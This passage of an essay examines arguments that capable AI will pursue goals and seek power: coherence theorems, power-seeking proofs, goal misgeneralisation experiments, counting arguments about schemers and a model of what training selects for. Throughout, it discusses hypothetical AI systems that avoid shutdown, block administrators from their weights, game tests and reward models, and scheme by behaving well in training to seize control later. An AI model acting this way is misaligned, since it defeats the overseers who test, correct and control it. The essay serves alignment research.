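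Researchers may not know in advance which distinctions between goals will matter. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that might try to block administrators' access to the server holding its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose it did so in every test. Its goal might be to prevent any change to its weights, or only to finish its current task without interruption. If the tests always interrupted a task, both goals would get the same score, but they would lead to different predictions about what the model would do if an administrator logged in after the task was finished.

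## Whether capable systems must pursue goals consistently

Behavioural measures provide little information about how a system will act in situations that nobody has sampled. An argument from rationality might support predictions about those situations for every highly capable system, however developers built it. According to this argument, inconsistent choices leave a system worse off, so a sufficiently intelligent system will avoid them, and a system that chooses consistently pursues a goal.

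### The money pump

Imagine an AI assistant that manages a company's office lease. It prefers the north office to the south office, the south office to the west office, and the west office to the north office. Each preference is strong enough that it will pay $100 to switch. The company starts in the north office, and a broker offers three trades:

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
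| 1 | North | West | $100 |
| 2 | West | South | $200 |
| 3 | South | North | $300 |

The assistant favours every trade, but the company ends up back in its original office with $300 less, and the broker can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. An assistant that ranked the three offices in a single order would be safe from it.

Similar arguments apply to choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices satisfy a few conditions of this kind, it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Such an agent is coherent. The argument for AI risk is then that a superintelligent system won't accept sure losses, so it will be coherent and therefore maximise expected utility, which will lead it to protect itself and gather resources.

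The first step is open to question because somebody has to offer the trades, and an assistant that foresaw all three could refuse the first without changing its preferences. But Shah's 2018 objection is to the last step.

### What a twitching robot maximises

Consider a robot that only twitches. At each of three moments it can twitch left or right, and it happens to go left, right, left. There are eight possible histories. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history that occurs and 0 to the other seven, the robot has achieved the highest utility possible. The same construction works for any policy that picks a definite action at each point:

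U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise

The word "every" is important because, if the robot could still earn utility by twitching correctly after a mistake, it might do better by departing from its policy now to avoid being switched off later. With the function as written, one departure loses all the utility, so following the policy is always best.

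Every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't infer from coherence alone that a system will do anything in particular. We also can't recognise a money pump just by watching an agent's behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she may have wanted to make the trip.

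One reader objected that a superintelligent robot would gather resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a system trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous. But his robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors, which isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down and stops twitching, we can assign the highest utility to that history.

Shah also considers a world in which every action has a guaranteed result. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern gambles, so they would hardly matter there. The remaining condition is that a system that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. This lets us describe its choices among ten outcomes with one ranking instead of 45 separate comparisons. But the ranking can be in any order, and it would be very surprising if we could derive a catastrophe from its existence alone.

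Shah later conceded that calling a system an expected utility maximiser has content if we specify what the system would do in every situation, including those that never arise. If we could offer a system every pairing of the same three outcomes, we might find that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function over those outcomes would fit these preferences. He thinks his conclusion still holds, because coherence implies danger only if we add assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

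*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that if modelling a system as a maximiser is a good idea, the system will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. Dennett excluded the lectern from intentional systems on similar grounds, since attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't improve our predictions of what it will do.

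### Pressure towards consistency

Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but she thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also points out that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

She imagines an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these inconsistently from one decision to the next, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

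Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, two systems that behave identically today may behave differently later if only one of them has conflicting preferences.

She expects a system that makes its goals more consistent to end up with goals close to those it started with. For example, a system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red ball and sometimes fifteen might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for a particular sequence of trades. It would also pursue its goals more effectively because it would stop undoing its own work. The pressure to become consistent could come from the system itself, its designers or competition with more coherent systems.

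Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent about some simple gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years in which it could have changed them. It might not affect a system at all if the system has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Shah and Grace largely agreed after discussing this. Both accept that coherence could turn a system with weak or conflicting goals into one that pursues them consistently. Shah doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals.

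Another critic of Shah's essay argues that training would take care of that step. If developers score a system on later results, training will penalise policies that run in circles, so a preference for doing so won't survive. This argument is reasonable, but its premise that the system cares about outcomes comes from training, not from the money pump.

### Plans that need foresight

A stronger argument relies on the difficulty of the task rather than on coherence. Suppose we want a system to do something extremely hard that nobody has done before, such as protecting the world from other dangerous AI. Habits that worked in training won't be enough, so the system will have to consider many plans, predict their consequences, and choose one that works. If instrumental convergence holds, the plans it chooses will tend to secure resources and prevent interference. One reviewer of Shah's essay thought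 the ability to produce such plans was goal-directed behaviour almost by definition.

Shah agrees that a system would be dangerous in this way if it predicted the consequences of many plans, rated them by a measure that doesn't match what people want, and carried out the highest-rated one. If disempowering people would improve the rating, the system would favour plans that do so. But he doubts that a system has to work like this to be useful. It could predict what each plan would lead to and explain this to people, without carrying out any.

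He gives Google Maps as an example of software that plans without seeking power. The reviewer replied that Google Maps works only within a map that people have given it. A generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model would show that resources are useful. The reviewer also argued that it makes little difference whether a person carries out the plan. People who follow a plan they can't understand are acting as an extension of the AI, and if they can understand it, they might as well let the AI carry it out.

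This reply shows that asking for plans is not automatically safe, but it doesn't show that the plans will involve seizing power. A capable planner would know that more resources help, just as a good accountant knows how to embezzle. Whether it proposes plans that use this knowledge depends on how it rates plans. A system that rated plans by whether informed people would approve of them might reject plans that a system rating them only by results would choose.

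Chess programs provide a small test of the general claim. They plan far better than people, but another participant noted that none had been seen shutting down other programs on the computer to get more memory. Someone else then described how one might learn to do this. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close other programs. A chess program that used up memory early in a game could therefore end up with more of it and play better, and training would reinforce the habit. In this hypothetical case, the chess program gains resources without representing the other programs. So a system might seek resources without reasoning about them, and whether it does could depend more on the details of its software than on how well it plans.

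When Shah wrote his essays, he did not expect reinforcement learning with neural networks to produce AGI. He later thought it might, which made him think powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though he didn't think it was clear that they would be.

### Knowing how the world works

One part of the argument about hard plans has a mathematical counterpart. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions.

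They consider an agent that receives a goal and a record of events so far, and then chooses an action. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions to choose from
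- the rules of the environment never change
- for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The last assumption allows for imperfect agents. If δ is 0.75, the agent only has to succeed a quarter as often as the best possible agent.

Under these assumptions, anybody who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most:

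√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works half the time, a perfect agent at depth 201 reveals that probability to within five percentage points. An agent with a δ of 0.75 reveals it just as precisely at depth 801. So even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information about its environment if it does reasonably well at very long tasks compared with the best possible agent.

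The method gives the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when pushed, and we don't. We tell it either to press a red button and then have the door open on at most 70 of the next 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open on more than 70. A competent robot will press the button for the more likely result. We can estimate roughly how often the door opens by trying other numbers in place of 70 and finding where the robot switches buttons.

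Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see their whole environment or that act partly at random, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

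The world model in the theorem is separate from the agent's goals, which come from outside, and the same model applies whichever goal the agent receives. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If being switched off is part of the environment a general agent has mastered, the theorem supports the claim that the agent would know that being switched off will prevent it from finishing a task, but gives no reason to think the agent would try to avoid being switched off.

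The theorem also covers less of the world than its title might suggest. An imperfect agent may have learned nothing about very unlikely events, which might include an opportunity to take control from people. A system's knowledge of its usual environment also may not determine what it expects when that environment changes, as with the medical AI's new patients.

### Counting the goals that favour power

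Instrumental convergence is a claim about what most goals have in common, so mathematicians can study it by counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) does this for agents that always act optimally for their reward function.

Consider a robot that can either switch itself off or go through a door. Beyond the door are a library and a workshop, and it can stay in whichever it chooses. Suppose the three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders, and going through the door is best in the other four. With nine rooms behind the door instead of two, going through it would be best in 90% of the orders.

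Turner and colleagues call an option powerful if an agent that takes it can go on to do well under many different reward functions. They prove that, in environments with suitable symmetries, a powerful option is best for at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises this to at least three-quarters in one example. It also shows that the result applies to imperfect agents, as long as changing an agent's goal can switch it from one option to another, and more of these changes switch it towards the powerful option than away from it.

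Both results attach rewards to states of the world, whereas the twitching robot's utility function attaches value to whole histories. Someone who uses the theorems to predict an AI's behaviour has therefore already assumed that its goals concern states. The word "most" also refers to a count of goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Turner's own argument that trained systems don't generally try to maximise the reward used to train them. A theorem about agents that do maximise reward may therefore not apply to them.

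*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a different difficulty. It defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no such general notion of power can rank every pair of options. Running a shipping company and running a television network, for example, each make possible things that the other does not, so we can't predict which an agent will choose without knowing its goal. The paper argues that power is a better guide to an agent's choices when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then do almost anything that the alternatives would have allowed. The argument about catastrophe concerns that situation, so the difficulty is least serious there. But predicting that an agent will seek power still requires that it has goals and pursues them competently.

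### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect these theorems to training. Their title refers to Shah's two tests for a notion of objective, and Shah gave them feedback on the paper.

They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut itself down or do something else. It has never been in any of the states it can reach from there, so its training places no limit on how much the goals in the set value those states.

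The proof starts with a goal under which shutting down is best and swaps the values it assigns to two states. Such a goal must place a high value on being shut down, because the agent collects that reward only once, while it could visit some other states repeatedly. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, staying in one room forever might count as ten visits. Swapping the value of being shut down with the value of that room produces a new goal that fits the training equally well, but under which the agent stays on. If there are n states that the agent can keep revisiting like this, each goal that favours shutdown gives rise to n different goals that don't. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

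To go from 90% of the goals to a 90% chance, we have to assume that the goals are equally likely. An experiment that Krakovna and Kramar use as an illustration is evidence against this assumption. In the video game CoinRun, other researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. If every goal that fitted its training had been equally likely, its goal could just as well have been to stand beside some wall halfway along, since its training hadn't included those exact states. Instead, it followed a simple pattern from its training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but also that training makes some goals far more likely than others.

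We can work out how much this matters. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is w times as likely as each goal that doesn't. The agent's chance of shutting down is then at most w/(w + n):

| How much likelier each shutdown-favouring goal is | 9 states to revisit | 999 states to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 92% | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 99.9% | 91% |

These are upper limits, so a large w doesn't guarantee that the agent will shut down, but it does mean that the theorem gives us little reason to expect that it won't. We can't learn how large w is by counting goals. Developers who had trained a system to stop on request in thousands of varied situations would hope for a very large w, but training that rewarded persistence above everything else might make w less than 1.

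Krakovna and Kramar would like others to examine several of their simplifying assumptions, including that goals are equally likely and that the agent learns a goal at all. Because the theorem assumes the agent learns a goal, it doesn't establish the "probable" half of their title. A third assumption on their list is that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. Many AI systems that avoided being switched off would presumably return to their usual work, and training does affect how they value that. In the theorem, avoiding shutdown means taking any action other than shutting down, however harmless, so it doesn't imply that the agent would resist someone who tried to switch it off. *The Veto Variable* says that the proof still relies on an idealisation, but moves it from perfect behaviour to the set of compatible goals.

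### Whether larger models are more consistent

If capability pushed systems towards consistent goals, we might see this effect across a series of models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for it in the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers.

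In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes that the researchers sampled formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of groups, so these models' preferences were highly consistent. Utility functions also fitted the preferences of larger models better. These models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. They tended to value an intermediate state according to what it was likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

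This is some evidence against the idea that language models resemble the twitching robot. Their answers depend on the outcomes described in a way that a fairly simple utility function can summarise. But saying that one outcome is better than another is much easier than working to bring it about. A model could learn an orderly ranking from human writing, or give the ranking that the Assistant character would give, without using it to direct its actions.

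Mazeika and colleagues tried to test this link with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only slightly more than 60% of the time, and these were still stated choices rather than actions.

Larger models gave lower values to outcomes in which they gained power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions. These results show that a system can become more coherent without becoming more inclined to seize control. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

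Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in a different way, by asking whether models fail in the same way each time. They divide a model's error into bias, which is its average departure from the right result, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one another:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. To see how it works, imagine three robots that should each stop on a line:

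| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 cm past the line | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 cm past it half the time, 4 cm short half the time | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| On the line half the time, 4 cm past it half the time | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The first robot behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong place, and the second just seems unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because they reasoned longer about harder problems. But even among attempts at the same problem,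 variance made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts than in the short ones, although both were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. On the hardest ones, they were about as inconsistent as smaller models or even more inconsistent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

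Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, supports this only in part. Because it is a ratio, it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If a model's squared bias fell from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3, its error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 75%, even though both kinds of error had shrunk. Inconsistent results also don't imply inconsistent aims. A student who guesses at the hardest exam questions will give different wrong answers each time, but may still want to pass.

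The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers believe training had encouraged the models to pursue the right objective in these tasks. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. A system that behaved well in every test while waiting for an opportunity would show no unusual bias.

The two studies' results are compatible, because a model can rank short descriptions consistently and still fail to stick to a goal over a long task. A plan to take power from people would probably be long, and the system would have to keep to it through many mistakes and surprises. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A system acting in the world can rarely undo its actions and try again, but Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting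 errors to help too. Developers have good reason to build such methods, because customers want AI that can finish long tasks.

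## What training tells us about the goal that carries over

Even if we are sure that a system will pursue some goal competently, we still need to know which goal. In a series of small experiments, systems stayed as capable as before but did not want what their developers had rewarded them for, although that would have been the obvious guess.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the CoinRun experiment in which an agent ignored a coin that had been moved. (Koch is the Jack Koch whose essay Shah had answered, and Shah suggested the term "goal misgeneralisation".) The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. A program generated many different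 levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

In the test, with the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles on its way to the end of the level.

An observer using only the intentional stance would have seen the agent reach the coin in level after level, whatever stood in the way. The observer would naturally have concluded that the agent wanted the coin, and so expected it to go to the coin's new position. "It wants to get to the right-hand end" fits the training levels just as well and predicts correctly where the agent went, but nothing in the agent's behaviour in those levels favoured that description. The observer would still have correctly predicted that the agent would avoid the enemies.

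Counting the coins the agent collected would not have revealed the mistake. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

It was also unclear whether the agent wanted to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and is used in training to improve the agent's choices. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. Anyone who took these estimates to be the agent's desires would have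 expected it to stop at the wall.

The researchers then trained other agents with the coin randomly placed in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made agents much more likely to pursue the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped more. This is surprising because an agent that ignored the coin and always ran right would have lost very little reward in training. If it bumped into a moved coin about half the time, it would miss the reward in only about one training level in a hundred.

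In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. The researchers also tried training with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large. So we can't infer from the 2% result how much variety would be enough in a different task.

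Sometimes the intentional stance gives no prediction. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. An agent that wants yellow things and an agent that wants lines would have behaved identically in training. The trained agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where the line was in its way.

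In the last game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to pick up every key before opening the last chest, though someone who thought it wanted to open chests would have expected it to stop collecting keys once it had enough. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

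### A redundant question and a bad guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) looked for the same kind of failure in other systems. Their definition of a goal draws on the intentional stance. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view the system as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

One of their cases involved Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing ten example conversations in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in a sum such as *j* + *o* − 6, then works out the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled sums with one or three. But when a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had replied.

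If we assume that Gopher wants to give the user the answer and knows what 6 is, we would predict that it would answer immediately. The prompt also instructed it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Its behaviour instead fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The ten examples in the prompt, which played the role of training here, fit both that goal and the intended one.

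In another case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know in advance. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent lost points for each wrong sphere, and it could see its score. An observer who thought it wanted points would have expected it to abandon the partner after the first penalty or two and look for the right order. Instead, it kept following the partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues had not designed the training to produce this result.

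A system's own success can also put it in a novel situation. In a third experiment, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained in games of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Agents that trained in games of 100 steps had experienced periods with no monsters left, and behaved almost exactly like agents that trained in games of 200.

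In all these cases, the system still behaved like an agent. Langosco and colleagues checked this in a simple grid, using Orseau and colleagues' method for estimating the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. The probability was about 99.99% both for an agent that found its target in a new place and for one that competently went to where the target used to be. It was less than 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. So we could use the intentional stance successfully in the new situation, but only after watching the agent there to find out what its goal was.

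### The premise that is missing

When "get the coin" and "go right" both earn full reward in training, the reward doesn't determine which one a network learns. That depends on the network's inductive bias and on chance, including its random starting weights. Predicting what the network will do when the coin is moved therefore requires a premise about inductive bias, such as "networks of this kind usually learn a direction rather than an object when either would earn full reward".

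Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn, because they depend on simpler features or are achieved more often. Moving right is the same in every level, whereas a coin has to be recognised. An agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests when keys are easier to come by than rewards. These are only rough rules, though, and they don't make it obvious that an agent would prefer yellow to diagonal.

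We can learn more about inductive bias by training similar networks and then separating the features that went together in training. The gem experiment gives us a reason to expect the next network of that type to follow colour. This would be the kind of evidence Shah asked Koch for, and it doesn't require us to decide what the agent really wanted.

This is harder for features that are always the same in training. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. Its developers would have had no reason to include a pandemic in the training, and they would not think to vary countless other conditions. For example, the AI normally cannot overpower the people training it at any point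 in training.

Shah and colleagues say that thinking about goal misgeneralisation lets us conclude only that a system might learn either goal, not which one it will learn. They also note that they designed many of their examples to produce a failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some people have tried to do without a detailed premise about inductive bias by counting. Carlsmith's version concerns schemers, meaning AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. The argument goes like this:

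1. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it to survive and pursue that goal afterwards.
2. A system that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to do equally well in training.
3. So among the systems that do well in training, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Unless we have some reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take seriously the possibility that it will produce one.

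In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. Suppose a network is trained to add numbers below 10,000, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Each pair has 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to get those 992 right and give any answers to the rest. One picked at random would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. By this reasoning, the network should almost certainly fail to learn addition, but when researchers ran this experiment, networks learned to solve problems they hadn't seen.

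Networks can fail in this way, but ordinary training strongly favours networks that don't. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. Some of these networks did no better than chance on new examples, while the usual training method, using the same training examples, reached 98.5% accuracy.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we know no reason to prefer any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

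| How we choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick its two ends at random on the circumference | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a random radius and draw the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and we can't say which is correct until we know how somebody will choose the line. Similarly, we could count an AI's possible goals, the programs that would pursue them, or the settings of the network's internal numbers, and each count could give a different result.

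Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Their addition example counts every possible table of answers equally. If we instead count programs or settings of a network, simple rules get far more weight, because there are many more ways to implement them. Addition is a simple rule, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn it. Steven Byrnes argues that the problem with goals remains, because a single word can specify the goal of helpfulness, but many other goals can be specified just as briefly.

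This version is more plausible, but it depends mostly on the assumption about simplicity. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is a wrong estimate of its chance of landing heads, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 0.6. The number of wrong possibilities matters little if we have good evidence about which possibilities are likely. Similarly, the weights we used for Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals could matter much more than the number of goals in it.

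One participant in the discussion cited CoinRun as evidence on this point. The agents mostly learned to go for the coin, although an astronomical number of strange policies would also have collected it in every training level, including the 2% where it had been moved, and then behaved differently after training. But Byrnes's argument concerns systems that understand how training works. For such a system, every long-term goal fits the training data, because behaving well is the best way to serve any of them. CoinRun agents are far too simple to understand training, so their good behaviour doesn't refute his argument. Byrnes isn't sure the argument is a helpful way to think about the most advanced language models either.

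Belrose and Pope also offer evidence about inductive bias. They say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when a subtle clue suggests that it could escape. This is a better kind of argument than a counting argument because researchers can test it. It isn't decisive, since a schemer could pursue the same goal throughout and change its actions only because its opportunities had changed. A bias towards goals that carry over smoothly would then favour a schemer as much as any other model.

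*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, arguing that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers really train AI. For example, perhaps very few of the possible sets of genes that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Anybody who reasoned from that count would wrongly expect mice to have no legs. To predict legs, we need to know about natural selection and where animals live.

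### Asking what training selects

The main idea of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) is that training selects for patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that causes those patterns to be strengthened. A pattern can be as simple as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result. The post uses "motivation" to summarise behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything structured like a motivation, so it takes the intentional stance and adds an argument from training.

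The method has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what an AI's actions can cause during training, and how these results affect which patterns survive into the finished system.
2. List the motivations that the AI might have.
3. For each one, work out what it would lead the AI to do, and use the diagram to see how far this would strengthen that motivation.
4. Adjust the results for anything else that makes a motivation more or less likely to arise.
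5. Draw a new diagram for the situation the AI will face after training, and work out what each motivation would lead it to do there.

The post's main example is an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. To see how this turns out, suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and fails correct code, and that the reward model gives up to five points but is easily impressed by confident comments. The numbers here are invented:

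| What the AI is motivated to do | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Pass all the tests | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Pass all the tests and impress the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Get as much reward as possible | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gain power in the long run, and so do well in training | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Training therefore works against the motivation the developers wanted, because their reward is flawed. It doesn't distinguish between the last three motivations, which produce the same code.

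These motivations would lead to different behaviour in other situations. Suppose the developers sincerely offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will retrain it as a result. An AI that wants long-run power has a reason to refuse, so that the developers will still release it. The post predicts that after release the power-seeking AI will look for ways to gain control, and that the reward-seeking AI is somewhat likely to keep doing whatever training would have rewarded. An AI with a mixture of narrower motivations, which the post calls a kludge, could do almost anything, depending on what those motivations were.

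*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies this to AI systems that cheat on their tasks. If an AI cheats because it wants reward, a more capable version might invent new ways to get it. If it cheats out of a collection of habits that happened to score well, it probably won't come up with a strategy unlike anything in its training.

Much of the result depends on step 4. The post compares the whole method to updating probabilities on evidence, with the reward as the evidence. Suppose wanting reward earns enough extra reward that training favours it eight to one over wanting correct code. If wanting correct code was twenty times as likely before training, it is still 2.5 times as likely afterwards, but if it was only four times as likely, wanting reward becomes twice as likely. When two motivations earn the same reward, training doesn't change their relative chances.

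So we need to know what makes a motivation likely in the first place, and the considerations in the post point in different directions:

- A single general motivation may be simpler to represent than a separate one for every type of task. This favours wanting reward or long-term power over a kludge.
- There are many possible long-term goals, which favours power-seeking if we accept the counting argument.
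- Habits are quicker to use than plans, which favours a kludge. Wanting reward also takes less reasoning than wanting power and working out that reward is the way to get it.
- A network that has learned from human writing, with a clear description of how its developers want it to behave, may start out close to what they intended.

The post doesn't estimate how large these effects are, but it says current models seem to stay fairly close to what they learned from human text. Many probably finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them.

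One argument is that more varied training will make kludges less likely. When the AI has no suitable habit for a type of task but can work out what would be rewarded, training strengthens the general motivation that led it to work that out. But developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one narrow motivation for each would be enough.

The model also leaves out factors that could matter more than any it includes. Developers test their systems and change the training if they dislike the results, which may remove an AI that openly wants reward but spare one that hides its aims. What a system learns early in training can also stop it from ever trying something that would have brought reward later. The follow-up adds that an AI's reflection on its own motives might be the main influence on them, and that motives may change after release as AI systems communicate and remember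 more.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The agents in CoinRun learned to go right when their developers wanted them to get the coin, but both goals concerned the same game. Language models can apply what they learn well beyond the task they were trained on. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model became malicious in unrelated conversations after they fine-tuned it (gave it further training) to write insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

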